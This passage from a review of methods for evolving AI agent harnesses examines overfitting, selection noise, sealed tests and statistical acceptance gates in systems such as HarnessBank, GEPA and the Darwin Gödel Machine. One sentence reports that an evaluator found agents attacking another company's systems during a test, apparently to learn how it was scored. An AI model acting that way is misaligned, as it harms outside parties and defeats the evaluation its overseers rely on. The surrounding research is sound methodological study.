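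HarnessBank also departs from MAP-Elites by always choosing the harness with the highest search-set score as the parent to edit, rather than an elite drawn at random. This parent may be the original harness. The other elites still matter because the evolver can read the whole archive and combine repairs from different cells. The search is therefore close to a single-lineage search that can reuse earlier repairs.

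A lower-scoring agent may be a better starting point than the best scorer. Wang and colleagues assembled four groups of four evolved agents and used the same procedure to produce three modified versions of each agent. The highest-scoring agent did not have the largest average gain in any group. This comparison is somewhat unfair to high scorers, which have less room to improve and may still produce the best modified versions. But it suggests that a search loses something by modifying only the highest scorer.

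Combining repairs seems to work fairly often. Luo and colleagues report that on most of their benchmarks, the strongest harness combined repairs from different cells. Wang and colleagues took eight evolved agents and tested two groups of changes from each, separately and together. In six cases the complete agent scored higher than the original agent with either group alone, and in the other two a single group did better. GEPA can optionally merge the best prompts from different lineages, which raised the average score from 65.2% to 66.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9% to 52.4% with Qwen3 8B.

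### One repair, from diagnosis to cell

The task model in HarnessBank's main experiments, Qwen3.6-27B, reasons in writing before it acts. On the coding benchmark LiveCode, the harness allowed the model 8,192 tokens, and it sometimes used them all on reasoning and produced no answer or command. The evolver found these empty turns in the records of failed attempts and named the cause "thinking-runaway".

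The original harness already retried after an empty turn. The evolver's repair also turns off the model's written reasoning when the harness detects a runaway. The repair is control code, so it belongs in the cell (runtime, thinking-runaway). It sends a signal whenever it acts, so the screening program can confirm that it ran.

On the search tasks, this repair raised the share solved in a single attempt from 64.6% to 79.4%. Luo and colleagues compared it with two simpler changes. Raising the token limit sixteenfold gave 71.1%, and turning off written reasoning gave 73.2%. The token limit is a setting, so that change would belong in (config, thinking-runaway) and could stay in the archive without beating the recovery code. If both had been in the same cell, the archive could have kept only one of them.

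On BrowseComp+, a web research benchmark, the evolver then combined this repair with one for a different cause of failure. The second repair makes the agent verify its answer before finishing. The combination had the highest search-set score, and the search returned it as the final harness.

### Does sorting by cause limit overfitting?

The argument in *HarnessBank* has three premises:

1. The same causes of failure recur across tasks, so a repair for one of them also helps on tasks that the search did not use.
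2. The WHY labels identify those causes.
3. An archive sorted by task preserves candidates that are fitted to particular search tasks, which sorting by cause avoids.

Thinking-runaway, in which a model runs out of tokens while thinking, illustrates the first premise because it has little to do with the subject of a question. Luo and colleagues found it to be the dominant failure on four of six benchmarks. All four used the same task model, but a user who plans to keep that model would still benefit.

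However, two repairs with the same failure label can differ in how well they carry over to new tasks. For "stops without checking the answer", one repair might recalculate every total in the spreadsheet while another only rechecks column F. Both are control code, so they compete for one cell, and the archive keeps the one with the higher search-set score. If all the errors in the search set are in column F, the narrow check may well score higher because it finds the same errors in fewer steps, and the archive would then discard the more general repair.

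Preferring general repairs would also have a drawback. Wang and colleagues compared 16 groups of specific changes with generic reminders to check tools and verify results. The specific changes did better in 15 cases, and the reminders lowered the average score in two of the four settings. The comparison included tasks that the searches had used, so overfitting might explain part of the advantage. Still, it seems a repair has to be fairly specific to help much, and we can't tell from the label whether it is specific to the failure or to the benchmark.

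The second premise is weaker, because the labels are a language model's hypotheses. On AppWorld, the evolver attributed one failure to missing knowledge and wrote a repair that supplied it. The repair failed the screening, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the task was beyond the model's ability. Some labels are much easier to verify than others. A program can detect a response that ends without an answer, so we can be fairly confident that thinking-runaway is real, and the comparison with a larger token limit supports the diagnosis. The label "careless wrong answer" depends far more on interpretation.

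Luo and colleagues reply that a wrong label does little harm, because labels only affect which repairs the evolver tries, and whether a repair counts depends on its measured results. They calculate that if a fraction ε of labels are wrong, filling a cell takes 1/(1 − ε) times as many candidates, or 1.25 times as many when one label in five is wrong. They argue that the final harness stays the same because the search chooses it by score, regardless of its label.

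This assumes that wrong labels don't change which harnesses the search produces. But they could, since a mislabelled harness can displace a useful repair from its cell before the evolver has combined it with anything. More importantly, the reply weakens the original argument, because the archive's top scorer becomes the final choice. As in any MAP-Elites archive used this way, sorting by cause can limit overfitting only by changing which candidates the search discovers.

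Luo and colleagues did not test a simple archive sorted by task, on the grounds that it "overfits by construction". The objection has some merit. If an archive keeps the best candidate for each search task, and the evolver can read its attempts at those same tasks, a prompt that contains the answer to file 5 will stay in the archive permanently.

GEPA is less exposed to this kind of overfitting. Its evolver reads transcripts only from the feedback tasks, so it cannot directly copy an answer from a selection task into a prompt. A candidate must also improve on its parent on feedback tasks before it enters the pool. A specialist like R can influence later candidates, but GEPA returns it only if it has the highest average score. Agrawal and colleagues report that instructions evolved this way lose less performance between validation and test than earlier research would suggest, which they attribute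 to both better models and GEPA's design.

The GEPA paper also describes a use in which overfitting is the aim. When a user only wants good solutions to a fixed list of problems, such as writing fast code for a particular chip, GEPA can use the same problems for feedback and selection. It sorts its archive by tasks solved in both uses, so the normal version's protection against overfitting comes largely from keeping the feedback tasks separate from the selection tasks. HarnessBank, which sorts its archive by cause of failure, lacks this safeguard during the search. It uses the same search set to diagnose failures, screen harnesses and choose one, with a sealed test only at the end.

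Neither method would catch the rule about column F. In GEPA, the rule would make the harness that contains it the best on most of the selection tasks, which come from the same benchmark. In HarnessBank, the harness with the rule would have the highest score in the archive and become the parent of every new candidate until another harness scored higher.

Even when the archive contains a more general harness, the search may not return it. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents, Luo and colleagues found a combination of repairs that did better on unseen tasks than the harness their search had chosen, although it had ranked lower on the search set.

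## Statistical theory: why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

A search can pick the wrong harness even when none of its candidates is overfitted, because scores depend partly on luck. Sengupta ran 13 configurations of a software agent once each on the same 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The highest scorer solved 36 tasks, while a control with every improvement method switched off solved 29. But Sengupta found from the event log that the top configuration had accepted no changes, so it was in effect a second run of the control, and its seven extra tasks were luck.

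### Selection noise in numbers

Suppose an evolver writes 20 harnesses that are all equally good. Each has a 50% chance of solving any of 40 tasks, and the search runs each harness once. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the true success rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

or 7.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore looks about 7.9 × 1.87 ≈ 15 points too good. It solves about 26 tasks during the search and about 20 when someone runs it again.

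This table gives the average excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of candidates and tasks:

| Equally good candidates | 40 tasks | 160 tasks | 640 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The excess grows slowly as candidates are added, but halving it takes four times as many tasks. Running each harness three times on the 40 tasks would reduce the excess for 20 candidates from 15 points to 8.5. The excess is also smaller when most tasks are very easy or very hard. If every harness always solves 15 of the tasks, never solves another 15 and has an even chance on each of the last ten, the excess is about seven points.

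Candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to separate the two parts. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates, e the standard error of a score, and κ the average height of the best of K standard normal draws (1.87 for K = 20). Then, on average,

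winner's measured lead over the average candidate = κ × √(s² + e²),

real share of that lead = s² / (s² + e²).

If the 20 harnesses have a true spread of three points, the winner appears to lead by 15.8 points, of which only 2.0 are real. With 400 tasks, it appears to lead by 7.3 points, of which 4.3 are real. A larger set of tasks thus gives a more accurate score and a better choice of harness.

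These calculations assume that the candidates' errors are independent. In practice, candidates attempt the same tasks and share some of their errors. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score rises and the ranking stays the same, so only the unshared part of the error belongs in e. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that builds machine-learning models automatically, measured a selection bias of 0.27 points where a standard formula for independent errors gave 1.30.

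Selection noise in agent improvement can still be large. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better than the current version. In preregistered runs, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 items used for selection than on held-out items. With 256 selection items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In a separate test of GEPA, the gain on 16 validation items exceeded the held-out gain by up to 26 points.

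Some of this excess may come from overfitting to the selection items rather than from selection noise. Comparing search scores with held-out scores does not show how much comes from each.

### Adaptive reuse

The evolver writes each batch of candidates using the scores of earlier batches, so information about the scoring tasks gradually enters the harness. If it instead wrote all its candidates before any were scored, researchers could simply correct for the number tried.

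Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to demonstrate the problem. They generated 20,000 randomly labelled examples, each with 10,000 random measurements, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Any classifier's true accuracy on random labels is 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout. The holdout was no longer an independent check because the analyst had used it to choose the measurements.

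Coding agents can overfit in the same way. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on benchmarking agents that operate computers, describes a coding agent's search for a method that predicts a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. The agent had data from six models and could revise its method after seeing the validation error. Across 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. On a seventh model, which the search had not used, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00 points.

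One remedy is to give the searcher less feedback. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so competitors learn nothing from small fluctuations. With n test examples and k submissions, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's error bound is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 4,000 examples, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only 13%.

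Blum and Hardt also describe an attack on ordinary leaderboards. A competitor submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote for each answer. The vote adds up the small advantage that each kept set has on the hidden answers. An evolver that combines edits from several elites might do something similar by accident. If each edit suits a few particular search tasks, the combination could be fitted to many of them. Luck that varies from run to run would not add up in this way, because it does not carry over when the combined harness runs.

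Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout score with random noise added, which can happen only a limited number of times.

They also prove a general bound, which multiplies the risk for a fixed candidate by the number of feedback histories that could have led to the final candidate. For example, a fixed harness tested on 400 validation tasks has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring at least 12 points too high. Ten accept-or-reject decisions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories, which raises that limit to about 1%. With 40 tasks, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. It is also not useful for HarnessBank's search scores, because the evolver reads full transcripts of the tasks that determine them.

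Heavy reuse of a test set does not always cause serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found that the public scores stayed within the expected random variation. But that competition had 3,600 public test examples, far more than a typical harness search uses.

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) accepts noisy selection and draws a new sample of 20 tasks from the training pool each round. Three agents compete on these tasks, and the results update ratings like those of chess players. There is no validation set, so the evolver can learn from every evaluation. Borthwick and colleagues calculate that if the three agents have true success rates of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one comes first in only 45% of rounds. They argue that this is enough, because a slight preference for better agents adds up over many rounds.

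They have some evidence that accurate selection can use too many evaluations. When they halved the validation sets of GEPA and a simple greedy search from 200 tasks to 100, which left more evaluations for new candidates, test scores improved in all eight comparisons. However, their ratings are a weak way to choose the final agent. In simulations where each agent attempted 600 tasks in total, the ratings put the best agent first only 44% to 52% of the time. Frequent resampling also requires a large pool of tasks, and Terminal-Bench has only 89.

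### What a sealed test can remove

A sealed test is one that the search cannot access and that researchers use only once, after finalizing every choice, including which harness to report and how much computation it may use. That single evaluation may include several attempts per task.

A sealed test removes the bias from both selection noise and adaptive reuse, however many candidates the search tried, because the luck that helped a harness win the search has no connection with its luck on the test. The winner of the 20 equal harnesses scores about 65% in the search but averages 50% on the sealed test.

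A sealed score is still an estimate, and with 40 tasks and one attempt at each, it will often be eight points too high or too low. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was typically off by about six points. A sealed test also can't reveal shortcuts that work on both search and test tasks, or show whether a gain came from a better method or from extra computation. If researchers repeat the whole search ten times and report the best sealed result, selection again biases the reported score upward.

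Luo and colleagues must have tested at least one other harness besides the chosen one on some of their withheld tasks, because they know that another GDPval harness did better there. This does not bias the main result as long as they did not use test scores to choose the harness.

The sealed test must also be secure against the agents themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents had attacked another company's systems during a test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

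### HarnessBank's gates

HarnessBank's three-gate screening of new harnesses also guards against luck. After a crash or grader timeout, the first gate has the system repair the fault and repeat the run instead of counting a failure. The second rejects a harness whose score rose although its new code never ran. The third tests whether the gain over the parent is statistically significant.

For the last gate, HarnessBank takes each task's average score under the new harness and subtracts its average under the parent. It then calculates

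z = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n),

where n is the number of tasks, and requires z ≥ 1.96. For example, a mean gain of 12 points over 25 tasks, with a standard deviation of 30 points, gives z = 12 / (30/5) = 2.0 and passes. Comparing the two harnesses on the same tasks prevents differences in task difficulty from obscuring the gain.

In a large sample, a harness that is no better than its parent has a 2.5% chance of passing. That is low for one candidate, but a search that tries four per round for ten rounds tests 40. If all 40 are worthless and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

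1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64.

On average, one of the harnesses will pass by chance. Small subsets of tasks make false passes somewhat more likely because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. With 20 tasks and roughly normal differences, each harness has about a 3.2% chance of a false pass, and the chance of at least one is about 73%.

A stricter threshold of z ≥ 3.02 would limit the chance of any false pass to 5% in a large sample, but detecting the same gain would take about 2.4 times as many tasks. HarnessBank instead relies on later steps to catch false passes. A harness that passes by luck must still do well on the full search set, and the final winner is evaluated on the sealed test. The gate still seems useful, since Luo and colleagues found more false elites in the archive when they removed the gate.

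They apply the same threshold to the sealed results, where small tests cause the opposite problem. On SWE-bench Verified, the final harness gained 5.1 points on 26 test tasks, with z = 0.78. Since z grows with the square root of the number of tasks, the same gain with the same variability would reach 1.96 at

26 × (1.96 / 0.78)² ≈ 164 tasks.

Even then, a harness with a true gain of 5.1 points would reach the threshold only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 335 tasks. The search-set gain was 13.9 points. Luo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise rather than overfitting, but 26 tasks are too few to tell which it was.

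### Tests that allow continuous checking

A z-test is valid only if researchers decide beforehand when to look at the result. Suppose a system checks z after every task and accepts the harness as soon as z reaches 1.96. A worthless harness then has another chance to pass after each task, and if the test continues long enough, its z will eventually reach 1.96 by chance. Anytime-valid tests remain valid however often someone checks the result.

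*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) builds its test from a series of bets. PACE runs the current agent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores any task on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its wealth on the candidate for each remaining task. If only the candidate succeeds, the wealth grows by half, and if only the current agent succeeds, the wealth halves. PACE accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, while a candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

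If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. However, PACE can miss small improvements, because with bets of this size, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the tasks on which the two agents' results differ.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that revised their own prompts, using 40 tasks to decide which changes to accept and 120 separate tasks to check them. In one experiment, the original prompt contained a harmful instruction that the model could remove. A greedy rule, which accepted every change that raised the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no real improvement. PACE accepted only the useful change, but so did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks.

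In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false improvements. PACE made fewer than one change per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the greedy rule and stayed near its original accuracy with PACE. But when a milder harmful instruction left less to gain, PACE improved the agent by 14 points and the greedy rule by 18.

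Fewer false acceptances do not guarantee a better agent. Hu and Tang tried two more careful acceptance rules in their pre-registered runs. One adjusted each score for the likely amount of luck, and the other confirmed the winner on separate items. Neither beat the greedy rule on final held-out accuracy, possibly because a lucky current version has an inflated score that later candidates must beat on the same items. This makes even a greedy rule stricter over time, which Hu and Tang call lock-in.

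PACE's 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so a search that independently tests 40 worthless candidates can have up to an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Hu and Tang point out that even this limit fails if the search first uses the test items to pick the best of several candidates, or reuses those items from round to round.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the risk for the whole search by dividing an error budget between the tests. If the total risk is δ, the k-th test can use

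δ / (k × (k + 1)),

and these amounts never add up to more than δ. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Each candidate must be final before its test starts and must then face new evidence. Candidates also cannot change the grader or the record of how much of the budget remains. In one simulation without such a test, a system adopted changes that looked better on eight quick comparisons, and 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

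This guarantee can require a lot of evidence. By a formula in the paper, about 8,100 paired comparisons are enough to give a simple version of the first test an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points. More efficient tests need fewer. If the comparisons draw repeatedly from a fixed pool of tasks, the guarantee covers only performance on that pool. A harness that exploits the pool's quirks would correctly pass, because it does score better on those tasks.

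SEA, the agent system in Sengupta's paper, builds on this method. Its gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and calculates a lower limit on the gain that stays valid even if the results are checked continuously. It then subtracts an allowance for how much the edit changes the distribution of results. The new harness passes unless the remainder is below zero by more than a small tolerance. SEA spreads its error budget over an unlimited number of edits, but Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when an agent generates both the edits and the situations that test them.

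The gate was also too slow for the main experiments. A round took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for SEA's other scheduled methods combined, so Sengupta switched the gate off. When Sengupta ran it alone, it accepted no edits, which avoided false acceptances but also left the agent unimproved. This unchanged agent had the highest score of the 13 configurations.

### How an archive changes the odds

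An archive adds selection noise to the final score only if it leads the search to test more candidates. If 20 equally good harnesses compete in a single group, the winner's score is about 15 points too high. If they are divided into five cells of four, each cell's elite has a score about eight points too high on average. But the best of the five elites is still the best of all 20, so its score is also about 15 points too high.

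Separate cells limit the damage from one lucky harness. In a single-lineage search, a lucky harness can replace the only one the search keeps. In an archive, it replaces at most one elite and leaves the other four available. HarnessBank benefits from this mainly when it combines repairs, because it always edits the highest scorer.

The archive also gives lucky harnesses more places to survive, especially in HarnessBank, where each newly named cause of failure opens a cell with no elite to beat. A false elite that fills such a cell may stay there for the rest of the search.

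The amount of evidence behind each elite matters too. Suppose an archive keeps the best harness for each task and runs each harness only once per task. If every harness has a 5% chance of solving a hard task, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 40 will solve it and look like a specialist. HarnessBank compares elites by their results on the whole search set, so one lucky attempt counts for much less. This gives its archive a statistical advantage over one that judges each task separately, whether or not the labels identify the real causes of failure.

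Diversity could help most if researchers tested the elites again before choosing one. Suppose they run five elites once on 40 new tasks, which gives each score a standard error of 7.9 points. If the elites' true success rates have a standard deviation of three points, the elite with the highest new score is on average 1.2 points better than the average elite. If the standard deviation is six points, it is 4.2 points better. Retesting an archive of near-copies would gain little because their true success rates would be similar.

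Very different harnesses also tend to fail on different tasks, so their scores share less random error. If the spread in true quality and the unshared error both doubled, choosing the top scorer would bring twice the real improvement, and the winner's score would overstate its quality by twice as much. Researchers would need another set of tasks to measure the winner's quality. HarnessBank doesn't include this extra round of selection.

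## Controlled comparisons: a diverse archive against a single line of descent

The most direct way to test whether an archive limits overfitting is to run the same search with and without one, then compare the best agent from each on unseen tasks. Both versions need the same evolver, permitted edits and number of evaluations. Each also needs several runs, because the result of a single run may be due to chance. The comparisons available so far meet some of these conditions but not all.

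### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first such comparisons in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, so it is both task agent and evolver, although a separate model reads its logs and suggests changes. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a score on coding tasks instead of a proof.

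The search starts from one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. It creates 80 new agents. Each one enters the archive, whatever its score, if its code runs and it can still edit other code. The archive has no descriptors or cells, so no agent displaces another, and the archive can hold near-copies.

Any variety has to come from the choice of parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

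w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children yet gets w = 0.5. A weak agent that solves 20% gets about 0.047, so the strong agent is roughly ten times as likely to be picked. Once the strong agent has three children, its weight drops to 0.125 and it is less than three times as likely.

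Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The original agent scored 20% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on Polyglot.

| Version | Parent of each new agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | any archived agent, weighted by w | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
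| Fixed evolver | any archived agent, but the original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

These scores belong to an earlier generation of models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini), but the differences between the versions are still informative.

The version without an archive did very badly, but it doesn't represent single-lineage search well. It always edits the newest agent rather than the best one, so a harmful edit stays unless it leaves the agent unable to edit code. An ordinary single-lineage search would have gone back to the previous version. The greedy version is much closer to an ordinary single-lineage search, and it scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot.

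The family tree of the best SWE-bench agent suggests a reason. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a greedy search would not have built on them. This fits the stepping-stone argument, although luck may explain some of the lower scores.

The comparison is small, however. The Polyglot search used 50 tasks, so a difference of eight points is four tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A result of 30% would be unusual for the full system, but they give only one score for the greedy version. Older experiments in evolutionary computation repeated each version far more often. Lehman and Stanley, for example, ran their maze searches 40 times, though they did not test on new mazes.

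The table has the same limitation, since all its scores come from tasks that guided the search. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the original agent's score barely changed. Some of the gain was therefore luck or overfitting, even with an archive. Without a full-benchmark score for the greedy version, we can't tell whether a single lineage would have lost more. The experiment supports the claim that archives help a search reach higher scores, but it provides little evidence about overfitting.

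### Changing only the choice of parent

The GEPA paper comes closer to a controlled test because it compares searches that differ only in how they choose which prompt to edit, and measures the results on tasks the searches did not use. GEPA's selection rule produced roughly twice the test gain of always editing the best candidate. This is the most direct evidence that drawing on several candidates produces better agents for new tasks.

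A higher test score doesn't show that the archive reduced overfitting, because a better search can also raise the score. Suppose one search gains 20 points on the selection tasks and 12 on the test, and another gains 10 and 6. The first has produced a better agent, but in both cases the test gain is 60% of the selection gain. An archive that limited overfitting would raise that percentage.

The result is evidence that an archive sorted by task, like GEPA's, need not overfit, although GEPA's separate feedback tasks may partly explain the result. The experiment also covered only prompts and one small model.

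### HarnessBank against two other archives

Luo and colleagues compared HarnessBank with GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine on five benchmarks. All three systems improved an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B and used the same search and test tasks. Each search made between 780 and 2,310 task attempts, and on each benchmark the largest search made at most 2.1 times as many as the smallest.

On the sealed tests, HarnessBank's gain was statistically significant on four of the five benchmarks, compared with one for the Darwin Gödel Machine and none for GEPA. The exception for HarnessBank was SWE-bench Verified, where another method scored highest, but that benchmark had 26 test tasks, too few for the differences in score to mean much.

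All three systems keep archives, so comparing them does not test an archive against single-lineage search. The comparison might show which kind of archive is best, since HarnessBank sorts by cause of failure, GEPA sorts by tasks solved, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does not sort. But the systems also differ in other ways that could easily account for the result.

One difference between GEPA and HarnessBank is what they can edit. GEPA can change only prompts, but the agent's main problem on LiveCode was thinking-runaway, which HarnessBank fixed with control code. GEPA ran for 47 iterations there without finding a prompt that beat the original. Sorting its prompts differently would not have produced HarnessBank's fix, because no prompt could contain it. On three of the five benchmarks, GEPA's final score was that of the original agent, so these results can't show whether its archive overfits.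 AppWorld is more informative because GEPA did improve the agent on the search tasks there. The test gain was only 2.8 points (z = 0.97), which could reflect overfitting, selection noise, or a real improvement too small for the test to confirm.

The systems also differ in how carefully they check scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit any part of the agent, but it does not require score gains to be statistically significant. On LiveCode it selected an agent that had solved 73% of 15 tasks in a single run, but that agent solved only 53% when Luo and colleagues reran it. On Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, its final agent scored 1.1 points lower than the original. These results look like ordinary selection noise, which any of the three systems could reduce by making more attempts per candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's only significant gain was 10.7 points on AppWorld (z = 3.00).

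The evolvers may have differed as well. Luo and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.8 as HarnessBank's evolver but had Qwen3.6-27B write the edits for the two rival systems. If HarnessBank's scores in this comparison come from its main runs, it had a much stronger evolver than its rivals.

Researchers could isolate the descriptor's effect by keeping HarnessBank's evolver, gates and permitted edits, and filing the same harnesses by the tasks they solve. Luo and colleagues did not include this comparison.

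### Ablations that leave the archive in place

Luo and colleagues tested HarnessBank without its significance gate on Terminal-Bench 2. The full system scored 45.4% on the test, 9.3 points above the original harness. Without the gate, the search still chose the same final harness, so the test score did not change. But the archive now contained two false elites, meaning harnesses whose test gains were indistinguishable from noise. In one of them, the new code had never run. When they also removed a confirmation step, the archive gained three false elites and the test score fell by 1.6 points.

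The gate had its largest effect on when the search stopped. The full system finished after ten rounds, whereas both reduced versions ran to the limit of 20 because they kept mistaking lucky scores for improvements. Luo and colleagues examined rounds in which the search had already found its best harness and the new candidates made no real difference. When the search judged candidates by a single run or by the average of three, 62% to 76% of these rounds still appeared to produce an improvement.

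This is useful evidence for checking scores carefully, but every version in the experiment had an archive. Luo and colleagues defend the archive by pointing to the combined repairs in their final harnesses and the variety of accepted edits, which were not limited to prompts. However, a single-lineage search can also combine repairs by adding the second to a harness that already contains the first. The archive matters when the second repair would otherwise have been lost, for example because the evolver wrote both in the same round and only one could be kept. It is hard to know how often this happened because no run lacked the archive.

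*LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and a MAP-Elites archive to evolve programs for medical decisions. In one task, the program decides whether to ask a patient another question or give an answer. Candidates attempted only some of the cases during the search, so the system used two techniques to make their scores more stable. The evolved program answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.8% without one of the techniques and 43.0% without either. Here too, the ablation shows that reducing noise helps, but every version used the archive, so the ablation doesn't measure the archive's effect.

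Another result from the same paper suggests that a MAP-Elites archive does not prevent overfitting. Sviridov and colleagues evolved a program that judges how urgently patients need care, using a benchmark of 45 short case descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 87.1% on that benchmark, but was only 75.1% on an independently written set of cases. There it still recognised every emergency, but rated too many milder cases as urgent. Sviridov and colleagues conclude that the program had partly specialised in the first benchmark. The second set may also have been harder, and the archive could still have reduced the overfitting.

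### DarwinX and the merged specialists

In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that keeping a diverse archive explains their agent's gain on unseen tasks. They evolved the harness of Monet, an agent made by Salesforce.

DarwinX stores every harness it tests in a family tree, together with its edits and its score on each task. A new harness has to extend what its parent can do without giving up much of what the parent already does. Let Δₜ be the change in success rate on task t from parent to child. The search calculates

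g = the sum of Δₜ over all tasks,

R = the total size of the negative Δₜ,

and considers the child only if g > 0 and R is no larger than a small tolerance. Suppose a new version of the spreadsheet agent reliably repairs three more files but can no longer repair one that its parent could. Then g = 2 and R = 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, DarwinX would reject this harness even though its total score is higher. A language model then reviews the evidence for each remaining child, and those it approves must pass a repeat test on tasks that their lineage could already solve before they can influence later rounds.

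This rule blocks edits that improve performance on some search tasks but reduce it on others. It would not block the rule about column F, because that doesn't reduce performance on any of them.

The search also develops several branches in parallel, each aimed at a different kind of task. When harnesses from different branches solve different tasks, DarwinX can merge their edits. It keeps the merged harness only if that harness solves every task that any of its parents solved.

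Zhang, Dai and colleagues used 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, a command-line benchmark, for the search and held out another 41. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the task model, the search score rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the held-out score rose only from 61.0% to 68.3%, or from 25 tasks to 28. The two scores are not fully comparable because the search score came from a changing subset of tasks, but Zhang, Dai and colleagues describe the search score as overfitted.

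Zhang, Dai and colleagues argue that the archive's diversity made up for this. Four specialist harnesses from the archive, all with high search scores, solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the held-out tasks, but they did not all solve the same ones. The merged harness solved 28. They call this "direct evidence" for keeping an archive instead of a single current best.

The scores are too close together to support that conclusion. The merged harness beat the best specialist by one task, and each harness had only one attempt per task. Suppose all five evolved harnesses were equally good, 31 of the tasks always had the same result, and the other ten were coin tosses. The scores would then have a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.25) ≈ 1.6 tasks, the same as that of the five actual scores (24, 25, 26, 27 and 28). The harnesses would also solve different sets of tasks by chance.

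Even the gain over the original agent is uncertain. A paired test of 25 against 28 tasks gives p = 0.45, meaning that a difference this large would be common if the two harnesses were equally good. The same procedure with GPT-5.5 also added three tasks, going from 20 to 23, but infrastructure errors caused three of the original agent's failures. According to an appendix to the paper, a different version of Monet, which predates the TerminalWorld search and has a separate bundle of skills, also solved 28 of the held-out tasks.

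Another DarwinX run, on web tasks, gives a reason to doubt that merging is essential. The search repeatedly tried to merge harnesses and reverted every merge, yet its gain was much larger than the one on TerminalWorld. That gain came from a short line of successive edits, although the archive may still have helped by offering a choice of parents. Zhang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the archive's effect and that the value of merging needs a controlled test. Such a test would need a single-lineage search with the same budget, and far more than 41 held-out tasks.

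### The archive as evidence for the evolver

An archive can also help by letting the evolver learn from records of many different agents attempting the same tasks, even if most of those agents never become parents. Two comparisons test this use with systems that all keep archives but show the evolver different parts of the record.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's evolver receives one failed attempt at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine sometimes gives the evolver two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by agents from two lineages at the same task.

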